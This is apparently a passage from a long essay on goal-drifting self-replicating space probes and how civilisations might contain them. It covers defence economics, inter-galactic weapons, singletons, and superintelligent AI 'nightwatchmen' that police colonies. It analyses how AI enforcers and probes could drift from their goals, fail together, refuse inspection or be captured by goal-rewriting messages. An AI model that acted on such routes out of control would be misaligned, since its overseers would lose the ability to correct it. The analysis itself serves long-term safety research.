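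His premise covers systems that settlers have had time to develop. But he expects colonists who fall behind to fight over newly occupied oases, where a seed has just landed and has few defences. A predator that followed close behind the front would therefore find the weakest targets.

How much a settled system must spend on defence depends on the relative costs of attack and defence. Let f be the share of its resources that a system spends on defence, and suppose an attacker must spend k units to overcome each unit of defence. A successful attack costs kf and captures the remaining 1 − f. It brings no profit if kf is at least 1 − f, which means that

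f ≥ 1/(1 + k)

If attacking a system requires 99 times the resources of defending it, the settlers can deter an attacker that wants only resources by devoting 1% of the system's resources to defence. They must devote half if attack and defence require equal resources, and 99% if defence requires 99 times as much as attack. Defence has the advantage when k is greater than 1, meaning that holding a system requires fewer resources than capturing it. The journey also uses some of the attacker's resources. If it uses more than the system is worth, as Hanson in effect assumes, the settlers need no defence against an attacker that wants only resources.

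The commenter who questioned Shulman's thought experiment feared the other extreme, in which fighting uses up all resources. This would not in itself help the Locusts, who would also need to guard their own systems. But it would leave the Eudaimonians with almost nothing for good lives, even if they never lost a system.

Shulman answered that stars are far apart and that settlers could at least use their resources quickly, before anyone took them. He accepted that the need for defence might interfere with very long-term plans, such as using a star's energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. Sandberg warns that resources used too early can achieve 10^30 times less than they could in the far future, and names early conflict as a possible cause. On that figure, settlers who hurried because they feared an attack could lose nearly everything,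 even if no attacker came.

Settlers may be able to deter attackers without matching their strength. Sandberg points out that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy can threaten a scorched-earth defence, using up its resources so that an invader captures nothing and loses the resources it needed for the journey. If an invasion uses resources equal to a tenth of the system's, the invader gains on average only if more than one attempt in ten captures the system intact. If settlers could destroy their resources in time in 95% of invasions, invaders would on average lose more than they gained.

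Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. A variant that wanted to rid the galaxy of its rivals would welcome their burning their own system. The threat deters attackers that do want resources only if they believe it, and the Eudaimonians have an obvious reason not to carry it out, because it would destroy the homes of the people they exist to create. They could make the threat more believable by giving the decision to a system that nobody could overrule, but that system might act on a false alarm.

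### Destroying a system without capturing it

Hanson allows that weapons able to destroy a distant oasis might take few resources, even if invasion takes many. He expects such weapons to leave the attacker without the oasis's resources, which makes them less useful to a predator that needs material for copies. But most of the oasis's matter would still be there, and a patient variant could bombard its neighbours first and send settlers later. Hanson suggests that colonists facing very fast and effective weapons would hide and choose unpredictable destinations.

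Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how Millidge, the AI researcher who is optimistic about competition, analyses three kinds of weapon in a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing important left to invent.

A laser beam arrives without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If all of a galaxy's stars powered one beam, it might deliver 10^35 watts to a target the size of a planet. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so the beam could destroy it in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but a habitat that changed course at random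 could be anywhere in a vast region by then.

Projectiles flying close to the speed of light can steer towards moving targets. At 90% of the speed of light, they would reach the Milky Way more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, so the defenders might have a long warning. The defenders can also make a projectile miss without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than the launch did.

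Invasion ships have to slow down before they arrive, which would reveal their position for thousands of years. They would then face defenders with all their industry at hand. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

This conclusion assumes a prepared defender. A civilisation that kept everything around its stars would be easy to cripple. Millidge's ideal defender takes the hydrogen out of its stars, spreads it among billions of moving habitats, watches the space around its galaxy and keeps spare equipment in hidden places. Wiblin notes that this uses energy somewhat less efficiently than building collectors around stars, so the defender has fewer resources for good lives.

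The defender's advantage grows with distance, so it is greatest against attackers from other galaxies. Wiblin describes self-replicating machines inside the defender's own galaxy as the attacker's ideal, and a mutation in a faithful lineage puts a variant there without any invasion. If the variant attacks from ten light years away, its information about a target is 20 years old when its laser strikes, compared with five million years in the intergalactic case. A projectile launched from the same distance at 90% of the speed of light arrives only 13 months after the light from its launch.

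A variant that arises inside a settled region can attack its neighbours from a short distance, but it begins with a single system, and they can attack it from the same distance. It would gain from hiding until it had built up its strength. A civilisation that watched only for outside threats could miss the more dangerous threats from within.

### Torres on war in a colonized universe

In a 2018 Nautilus article, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that colonizing space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. Torres drew on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, and assumed that no other species can colonize the universe.

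Torres first argues that settlers on different worlds would evolve apart, partly through natural selection but mostly by redesigning their own bodies and minds. Their languages, religions and politics would also diverge. Eventually they might be unable to understand one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious.

Groups that cannot trust one another face what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One group arms itself in case of attack, another takes this as preparation for war and arms too, and the danger grows although both want peace. People within a country avoid this by accepting a government with the power to enforce the law, which Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks that space is too big for such a government. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80 years to reach even a planet 20 light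 years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back.

The remaining hope is deterrence of the kind used in the Cold War, but Torres expects it to fail. There may be billions of species, so a victim might not know who had attacked it and so could not credibly threaten to retaliate. Defences have often lagged behind weapons, and a short period of weakness could be fatal. A peaceful species might therefore strike first, in case a neighbour became dangerous later.

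The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection. He expects minds that copy and redesign themselves to leave these drives behind, and so to be more peaceful than we are. He accepts that such minds could still have conflicting goals, but thinks Torres would have to show that such conflicts would lead to war.

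That reply is weak against self-replicating probes, because natural selection can act on them too. Ćirković himself appeals to natural selection elsewhere in the paper. In response to Torres's suggestion that minds with every kind of goal might arise in space, he argues that they would not be equally common. In his example, a machine whose goal was to make as many spaceships as possible would quickly defeat one whose goal was to make paperclips, and would then fill the universe with its values. The same reasoning makes Locusts a threat to Eudaimonians.

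His practical points about war are stronger. Between groups with similar technology, he expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. Like Sandberg, he notes that defenders could destroy most of what an invader came for, though not the star itself. He also dismisses Torres's suggestion of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and it would take at least tens of millions of years.

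He adds that an attacker would have easier options than war. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the stars in the Milky Way, billions would remain undefended, as would other nearby galaxies. These alternatives protect settlers during the expansion but not at its end, when every system within range may have an owner. To keep growing, a variant would then have to take occupied systems.

If the defender's advantage is as large as Ćirković believes, Torres's security dilemma is much weaker. A species has little reason to strike first if the strike will probably fail, and it can build defences that do not threaten its neighbours. Torres's argument also depends on settlers diverging from one another. Faithful copies of the same probe would still share a goal after millions of years and would have no reason to fight over who pursued it, so their goals would have to drift before they went to war.

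Ćirković thinks wars to spread an ideology would be rare, because "bad memes" would travel more easily as radio signals or self-reproducing software than with an army, and because defences against them would improve as computer security has. This is a good reason to expect fewer invasions, but a lineage that needs to keep its goals would still be at risk. A message that rewrote a probe's goal system would capture a star system intact, without using resources on a journey or giving the settlers a chance to burn anything. Faithful probes could protect themselves by refusing to run any instructions that lacked their makers' digital signature.

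## Preventing variants from spreading by coordination

A probe that refuses unsigned instructions protects only itself. A civilisation could also try to change the conditions under which variants compete, so that agents no longer multiply faster by dropping a concern for welfare. Bostrom argues that if evolution by default removes what we value, changing these conditions is the only remedy, and that only a single authority could do it.

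Bostrom first rejects trying to stop harmful variants from ever arising. Even accurately copied agents can still change as they grow, learn and share parts of their minds with one another. A society could prevent such changes only by banning experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. He would use prevention only as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI that is hostile to human values.

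### Changing which agents multiply

Bostrom proposes modifying the fitness function, the relationship between an agent's traits and the number of successors it leaves. An authority could ban the practices that give variants their advantage, such as outsourcing parts of one's mind. But outsourcing may be the most efficient way to do many tasks, so he prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. In the earlier example, faithful agents spent a tenth of their output on leisure, and variants that invested everything grew about 11% faster. A 10% tax on the variants' output would remove that advantage, and the revenue could go to the faithful agents.

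The aim is to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, which does not require eliminating all other agents. For example, robots that own property but feel nothing might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents end up with more wealth, even with a smaller share of it.

A power that governed only part of the world could not sustain such taxes and subsidies, because they would lower its output and rivals that cared only about output would outgrow it. Selection would then continue between powers instead of between individuals. Powers that were trying to protect flourishing might even give up their policies early, because they could foresee being outgrown.

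A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It has no rivals to outgrow it, so it can adopt policies that reduce output. It must prevent any group inside its borders from overturning its constitution. Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that included its own means of enforcement. A singleton could leave most of its inhabitants' lives alone and allow experiments, as long as it kept the ability to intervene later.

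War might also produce a singleton. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. Coalitions would then bargain for supporters, and some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the eventual winner, which could never abandon them. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a result that the parties could have agreed on at the start.

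He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. His argument is conditional, since he does not claim that evolution will remove what we value. He leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton today.

### Assadi's three conditions

A singleton may not be the only solution. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether such a future is good or bad. His historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. No one chose this outcome for humanity or could have prevented it.

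Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help competitors but have bad long-run effects. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a world government. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the rules themselves. A strong defensive advantage would let each group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands had this advantage until farmers learned to cross the ocean.

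Coordination is difficult when the parties cannot commit to how they will act in the future. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60:40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger state might use its new territory to demand more. One proposed solution is a "treaty bot", a machine that both sides build together to enforce the agreement.

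Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a flaw in the machine. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard this is. Contestants had to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked legitimate but would accept fake warheads. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass.

Faithful probes would coordinate more easily than states do. As Assadi notes, agents with a common goal have no collective action problem in the strict sense, although they may still struggle to share information.

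Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of these probabilities is one half, the result is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. This is a minimum because each condition only makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government might collapse, for example. If an evolutionary future still came about in a fifth of the cases where at least one condition held, the total would rise from 12.5% to 30%. Assadi also adjusts for the chance that humanity first dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI. A 20% chance of that would lower the one in eight to one in ten.

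The halves are only an illustration, and Assadi does not defend any particular numbers. He argues that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence. Three equal factors would each have to be about 21% or less to bring the bound below 1%.

The factors must be conditional probabilities because the three conditions are not independent. Strong defences make it harder for anyone to conquer the world, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence has the advantage. If that evidence lowered the last factor from a half to a quarter, the bound would fall to one in 16.

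Assadi is unsure that anyone can do much about the problem. He measures tractability by how much trying to prevent a bad evolutionary future would lower its probability, and he expects this reduction to be small compared with the reduction possible for more acute risks. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, people should also doubt that their own decisions can stop competition.

Trying to create a world government could be dangerous. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be exceptionally stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its people would have no better society to compare it with. Assadi also mentions Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors would decay, as old firms and legal systems do. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

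### When control is still possible

Hanson argues that coordination must take hold during a crucial era that begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. At first, the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, so it can send richer, better-equipped expeditions later to overrun unauthorised colonists. This becomes harder as growth and invention slow. Once enough colonists with varied goals are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home can no longer influence the colonization front.

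Sandberg's rule for when to wait for a faster probe also shows how pursuers lose their advantage. Suppose unauthorised colonists leave at 50% of the speed of light and the authorities follow ten years later at 60%. If neither side stops, the authorities catch up after 30 light years. If the colonists instead travel at 99% and the authorities at 99.9%, that distance grows to about 1,100 light years. If both travel at the same top speed, the authorities never catch up.

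Finnveden and colleagues count the departure of many independent colonization waves as a form of lock-in, because it could make global coordination impossible forever. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) concludes that a system of governance may have to be in place before the first interstellar colonists leave. Stone is mainly concerned with disasters that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation, and argues that even a tiny chance of such a disaster per colony becomes a near certainty over enough colonies and time.

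Hanson calls the same difficulty the "single failure problem" in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. If each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control, a civilisation with 1,000 colonies has about a 0.1% chance of at least one escape. With a million colonies, the chance is 63%, and with one colony in each of 4.1 billion galaxies, the civilisation should expect about 4,100 escapes.

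Hanson writes that one lasting failure can negate all the successes. That is true of a ban on expansion, because a single escaped lineage could settle everything the others had left empty. It is less true if faithful colonies have already claimed most systems and can defend them, since little would be left to settle.

### Identical goals installed before launch

The simplest plan is to give every probe the same goals before it leaves. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all its colonizers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law that their successors must share this desire. Communication delays then do no harm, because each colony enforces the laws on itself. But if a colony's goals drift, no one else is there to enforce the laws, so the plan depends on how faithfully a probe can preserve its goals.

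Bostrom expects colonizers to tighten their checks on successors as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. That may not be enough if the number of colonies is growing. Suppose there is one colony at first, with a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting, and the number of colonies doubles every generation. If better checks cut each colony's chance of defecting by 10% per generation, the expected number of defections per generation still grows by 80% and passes one after about 36 generations. To keep the expected total small forever, each colony's chance would have to fall by more than half every generation. Colonies also cannot keep improving their checks once technology stops improving, as it has in Hanson's model of the front.

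Bostrom also suggests that an agent that redesigns itself could first make a copy of itself and give the copy authority to reverse the change within a set period. Light-speed delay would not be an obstacle, because the copy would be on the same probe. The copy could also drift if it kept running and learning alongside the agent, so it would be safer to restart it from its original state for each decision.

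A singleton could also postpone wide colonization until it had developed the necessary controls. The galaxies that moved out of reach in the meantime would be a small loss if the delay prevented defections across billions of others.

### Probes that inspect their neighbours

Colonies could also watch one another. Hanson imagines an extreme case in which a strong central government lasts for a million years and every colonist works to prevent personality changes in their neighbours, descendants and future selves. Colonization would then be slow if all the colonists wanted it to be.

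The delay might be tolerable between neighbouring stars. A colony ten light years away would see a change in its neighbour after ten years, and a force travelling at half the speed of light would arrive 20 years after that. If the variant needed 500 years to build its next probe, as Freitas's design does, it would not yet have launched one. The same response would take 7.5 million years between the Milky Way and Andromeda.

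Like checks that restore altered probes, inspection would only have to catch a share of variants each generation that exceeded their selection advantage. Inspection also uses resources, so variants that skip it grow faster. If variants already have a 1% advantage and inspection slows the faithful colonies by another 1%, the inspectors have to catch slightly more than 2% of variants per generation.

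However, inspectors can stop a variant only if they can enter its system, and the defensive advantage that protects faithful colonies also protects variants. A variant could refuse an inspection, and its neighbours would then have to mount a resource-intensive siege or leave it alone.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every space probe carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", that would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligent AI, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It could forbid wasteful racing, the seizure of other people's resources, the creation of vast suffering, and experiments that might destroy the universe. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves.

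The proposal rests on the argument that rules between star systems must be enforced locally. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not know for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to someone else. A local enforcer could also make agreements between distant colonies possible. For example, someone on Earth might spend resources on what a person in Andromeda values, in return for a similar favour. Without an enforcer, news of cheating would take more than two million years to arrive.

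A variant could spread under this system only if both the colony's goals and its nightwatchman failed. If each failed independently once in a million launches, both would fail once in a trillion. Among 4.1 billion galaxies, the expected number of double failures would be 0.004. But if all nightwatchmen shared a flaw, they could all fail together while holding power over every settled system.

Forethought considers using several designs to reduce this danger, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of being unsafe. With one design, the chance that every colony is unsafe is 1%. With ten independent designs, each running a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one design is unsafe is almost 10%, but the flaw would usually affect only a tenth of the colonies. The expected share of unsafe colonies is the same either way. A civilisation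 that feared losing territory to variants might therefore prefer ten designs, because it would almost certainly keep most of its colonies. If a single unsafe colony could destroy the universe, one design would be better.

Selection could also act on the nightwatchmen. One that had drifted and allowed its colony to race would leave more copies of itself than a strict one. Nightwatchmen would therefore need the same protection against drift as the probes they guard, and inspecting one another would not fully provide it. Finnveden and colleagues warn that testers can drift when they encounter the information that changed the system they are testing. They suggest using many testers, so that a few unaffected ones can raise the alarm and have everyone reset. An inspector might also look for signs of a changed goal in another AI's mind without reading the argument that changed it.

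### Orders sent behind the front

A civilisation that discovered a mistake after launch would want to send corrections. Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. A colony that stays in one place will eventually receive such an order, but the front of the expansion is harder to reach because it keeps moving away.

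Suppose something goes wrong at the front at a distance D from home. The news takes D years to arrive if D is in light years, and by then the front has moved on. If the front advances at a fraction v of the speed of light, an order sent at once reaches it after a total of

2D / (1 − v)

years from the original event. The table shows the result for an event 1,000 light years from home.

| Speed of the front, as a share of light speed | Years until the order reaches the front | Distance of the front from home by then, in light years |
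|---|---|---|
| 21.2%, as in the example of Hanson's model | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 199,000 |

In the Hanson model example, a generation lasts 472 years, so the order would arrive about five generations late. A variant with a 1% advantage would have gained only about 5% on its neighbours by then. If the front moved at 99% of the speed of light, orders from home would be practically useless there, although they would still help colonies behind it.

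The recipients must also be willing to obey. A reader of Hanson's post doubted that even a governor with a garrison would follow orders from 25 light years away, since replacements would take generations to arrive. Installed goals could make colonies obedient, but if the centre's own goals drifted, its orders would still carry valid signatures and would spread the change to every obedient colony. A colony that ignored new orders would avoid this but could not learn of its own mistakes.

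### Limits on who may launch

Potential colonists are easiest to control while they all still live in one planetary system. Messages cross the system in hours, so supervisors can quickly test and reset an enforcer whose goals have drifted.

Finnveden and colleagues ask how much control an institution would need to survive against actors that do not share its goals. They assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce any number of AI systems with stable goals. In principle, it could assign one system to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall. Watching AI systems is harder, because a watcher may not understand a more capable system. The institution might therefore have to keep the best AI for itself or ban anything better.

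They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and from leaving for regions it did not govern, where they could grow until they became dangerous. It might also have to suppress some ideas, but probably only those that could change the goals of its own AI systems. Their main uncertainty about weapons is whether a cyberattack could do more damage if power were centralised than if it were divided.

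Unauthorised travel would stop being a threat once the institution controlled all accessible resources in space. A limit on launches might therefore be needed only until the civilisation's own probes were well ahead, since later rivals would find the systems on their route already occupied. But a civilisation that spent 1,000 years checking its goals would have to prevent every unauthorised launch throughout.

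In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a civilisation's central government to ban interstellar colonisation beyond some manageable limit. Independent colonies could undo its controls on population, economic competition and changes in values, and would lower the status of its leaders. The ban would leave the civilisation weak if it ever met an expanding one, but that meeting might be a billion years away. Under a permanent ban, a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with good lives would lose almost everything it hoped to gain.

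One reader doubted that such a ban could work, pointing out that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. AI enforcers might do better than human guards, but they could also start to treat the ban as an end in itself. It would be worse if the institution's own goals drifted before launch, since it would then be the only one able to spread its goals to the stars.

### Whether control could last

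Some people doubt that any institution could keep its character for millions or billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists what has prevented this in the past: rulers die, generations replace one another, governments cannot monitor everything, natural events disrupt societies, and people look for improvements. He thinks advanced technology could remove most of these causes of change, especially in a society of digital people, who need not age and whose surroundings a government could control completely.

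Competition between societies is harder to remove. A government with total control at home can still face an attack from outside, however advanced its technology. Karnofsky takes this objection from a critique on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, and gives several reasons why such competition might end anyway. The first group to develop AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take control of the Earth. The major powers might divide the galaxy between them and agree never to attack one another. Settled systems might also be easier to defend than to attack.

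Control of the Earth by one group, a treaty over the galaxy and a defensive advantage each have a weakness when copies can change. A group that controlled the Earth would create new rivals if it sent out colonies that later drifted. A treaty would bind the parties' successors only if they kept their ancestors' commitment to it, and light-speed delay would make violations hard to punish. A defensive advantage would protect drifted colonies too. Finnveden and colleagues list alien civilisations as an exception to their argument because aliens might be equally powerful, but expect any meeting to be billions of years away.

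Karnofsky distinguishes three possible long-run futures. Governments might lock in whatever they chose. Competition might fill the galaxy with the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, a largely predictable result. Or the future might stay open, perhaps because someone deliberately prevented the other two outcomes.

Karnofsky suspects that lock-in becomes more likely with time, because an open society has endless chances to choose it, while a few years under a government that wants it could be enough to make it permanent. This depends on how rarely locked-in societies open up. If an open society has a 1% chance per century of locking itself in and a locked-in society has a 0.01% chance of opening up, a society is locked in about 99% of the time in the long run. If both chances were 1%, it would be locked in only half the time. Karnofsky says he is far from confident about this part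 of his thinking.

He finds lock-in frightening by default, but allows that some kinds, such as permanent protection for human rights, could be good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The nightwatchmen's rules would have to be easy enough to revise that they don't preserve a moral mistake across the universe, but not so easy that variants could use the revisions to spread. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

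The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, travellers will be able to reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. After that, disasters and variants could not spread beyond each group. Forethought points out that most lives might come after the nightwatchmen switch off, so only a small fraction of all lives would be lived under surveillance. But nobody could then intervene if the inhabitants of a galaxy began creating suffering.

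## What variants do to the expected value of the reachable universe

The damage variants do depends on how much of the reachable universe they end up with and what they do with it. Filling a galaxy with machines that feel nothing would be a lost opportunity, but filling it with suffering would be worse than leaving it empty. Competition between lineages can also destroy value, whichever lineage wins.

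### Adding up the parts

Let f be the share of resources that welfare-producing lineages finally hold, w the value they create per unit of resources, and m the value per unit under variants. Let c be the value that racing and conflict destroy. If all the resources together count as one unit, the total value is

V = f·w + (1 − f)·m − c

In Shulman's even, waste-free split, f is one half and both m and c are zero, so V is w/2, half of what the Eudaimonians would achieve alone. The same split is worth less if the Locusts produce misery, and nothing if they produce as much misery per star as the Eudaimonians produce happiness.

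Setting V to zero gives the share that welfare-producing lineages need for the universe to be better than an empty one:

f = (c − m) / (w − m)

If w is 1,000, m is −1 and c is zero, they need to keep only one part in 1,001 of the universe to break even. They could lose 99.8% of it to variants and the total value would still be positive.

One reason to expect such a lopsided ratio comes from *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a 2018 paper by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. They distinguish minds designed to feel as good or as bad as possible from minds designed to do a job. The first kind might produce orders of magnitude more experience from the same resources. A human body, for instance, spends about 20% of its energy on the brain, only part of that on conscious experience, and only part of that on the most intense moments. A welfare-producing lineage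 would try to make lives go well, whereas Locusts would have no reason to make anyone suffer as much as possible.

The result is fragile, however, because nobody knows any of these numbers.

| Value per unit under faithful lineages (w) | Value per unit under variants (m) | Loss from racing and conflict (c) | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1 | 100 | 10% |
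| 100 | −1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | −1 | 0 | 9% |
| 10 | −1 | 5 | 55% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |

The value of w could be low if good lives are complicated. If pleasure is all that matters, a lineage can fill a galaxy with it efficiently. But many people think that a good life also needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and contact with reality, and that a world without one of these may lose most of its value. Intense pain, however, is bad by itself. One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz argues that this makes value harder to produce than disvalue, and so lowers the expected value of the future.

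In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider value as a product of factors. A civilisation that achieved 80% on each of ten factors would get only 11% of the possible value. A variant that perfectly preserved nine parts of a good life might lose nearly all the value by dropping the tenth. One reader objected that multiplying factors between zero and one leaves out futures worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe.

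The table treats c as a fixed loss, which suits suffering that the race itself causes but not wasted resources. A war that only destroys star systems can cancel the good that people would have done with them, but it cannot push the total value below zero. If the systems would have gone to suffering variants, destroying them even increases the total. Waste can still raise the break-even share. If faithful lineages had to use 99% of their resources for defence, w would in effect fall from 1,000 to 10, and they would need 9% of the universe to outweigh the variants instead of 0.1%.

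A low f and a high c also call for different remedies. Lineages with different plans for the stars could negotiate to reduce c. But as Carlsmith points out, Locusts that value rapid expansion for its own sake have no reason to agree to a deal, so negotiation could not recover the f lost to them.

### What variants would do with their share

Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask how closely future agents' preferences about the world would resemble the preferences we would have after careful reflection. The two sets of preferences could be parallel (both favor the same things), anti-parallel (one favors exactly what the other opposes), or orthogonal (each is indifferent to what the other favors). The preferences of a machine that wants only paperclips would be orthogonal to ours, because it has no objection to people flourishing and people have no particular objection to paperclips.

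Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a random change is much more likely to produce an orthogonal goal than an opposite one, because there are so many possible preferences. They add that goals could drift especially fast and far in digital minds, which lack the brain structure that keeps human cultures somewhat alike. On this view, most variants would be indifferent to welfare, and m would depend mainly on the side effects of pursuing their goals. The exceptions could be severe. Buhler warns about goals that almost promote happiness. These would result from small errors, which may be more common in copies than arbitrary new goals.

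If variants feel nothing, m is zero. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) argues that things can go well or badly for an entity only if it can be conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be it. Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers would not meet this condition, however much they built. A universe divided between them and a faithful lineage would be worth f times w, so any faithful share would make it better than an empty universe.

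If colonists at the front live hard but worthwhile lives, as Hanson expects, m is positive. With m at 10 and w at 1,000, a complete takeover by variants would be worth 1% as much as a faithful monopoly. A civilisation would regret the lost 99% but should still prefer this outcome to an empty universe. Hanson neither praises nor condemns this future. He can imagine better and worse worlds, and says his reaction would depend on which alternatives were realistic.

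A negative m requires suffering, and Gottlieb's account of where suffering comes from suggests how variants might cause it. Some people are sadistic, some act on a mistaken ideology, and nature causes harm through disasters such as earthquakes. But much suffering is a by-product of getting something cheaply. Factory farms exist because people want meat, and people might eat meat grown in a laboratory if it tasted as good and cost no more. Gottlieb hopes that technology will remove much suffering of this kind. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly think that a little concern for sentient machines could be enough to prevent most of their suffering, since doing so would probably not reduce their owners' productivity much. But a variant with no concern for welfare would not accept even a tiny loss of productivity to prevent suffering.

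Variants might also cause suffering on purpose to extort faithful lineages that want to prevent it. A variant could threaten to create miserable minds unless its neighbours handed over a star system. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention this kind of blackmail but expect it to use few resources, because uncooperative behaviour is bad for everyone. Locusts could still use it if it helped them expand. In that case m would depend partly on f, because the threat only works on lineages that care about the suffering.

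### Suffering on board the probes

The commenter who questioned Shulman's thought experiment worried that the probes might be sentient. If every probe that ran out of energy felt as if it were starving to death, the expansion could cause enormous suffering. The total value might then be negative, especially if the lineage created happiness inefficiently or used most of its resources on defence.

Heavy losses at the front make this worry more serious. Suppose a colony has to launch a trillion probes for one to arrive and settle a new system. If that system then supports ten billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, that makes 10^17 good lives, or about 100,000 for every lost probe. The good lives would outweigh the deaths unless one probe's death was at least 100,000 times as bad as one life was good. If Locusts took the system, nothing would make up for the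 deaths. Faithful probes would die in the race too, so a civilisation could not avoid this harm just by copying its goals accurately.

Shulman replied that probes would have little room for computation, because they consist mostly of engines, fuel and impact shielding. The factories and weapons they build would not contain much computation for their size either. The commenter agreed that a probe would be on standby for most of its flight, but thought that the programs controlling it might still suffer. A good controller probably needs error signals, such as a warning that energy is running low and that it should settle for a nearer but poorer system, and nobody knows whether such signals would be painful.

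Shulman answered that even if the control programs felt about as bad as possible, his conclusion would hardly change, because the minds that a lineage later created for their own sake would have far more resources and better conditions for computation, including lower temperatures. The commenter partly conceded, agreeing that if the probes carried instructions to create sentient beings for their own sake, and if people's current leaning towards benevolence lasted, those beings' experiences would probably dominate the total. The commenter now thought it more likely that the earlier view had been "at least somewhat too pessimistic".

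This exchange supports a w that is large compared with the suffering of the probes, but it does less to settle m. Nobody ever builds homes in a Locust region, so its control programs may be the only minds there. They might exist in vast numbers even if they use only a tiny fraction of the region's energy.

The weight given to those small minds can determine whether a future's value is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a future in which people spread today's mix of humans, farm animals and wild animals through space. That future's value was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small brains more weight. They had low confidence in several other assumptions that could also reverse the sign.

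The same choice could matter for probes. One mind made of 100 billion units contains as many units as a million control programs of 100,000 units each, so the two count equally if weight is proportional to size. If weight is proportional to the square root of size, the million programs together count a thousand times as much as the single mind. That would cancel the thousandfold advantage that faithful lineages had in the first example.

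It is also unclear whether a machine's ordinary state would be pleasant or unpleasant. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report Shulman's explanation for why evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals. One injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal improves them nearly as much, so animals need a strong motive to avoid injury. Designed minds need not share this history. Selection among probes might not favor intense pain either, since at a front where almost every probe dies, a lineage gains far more from one arrival than it loses from one more death.

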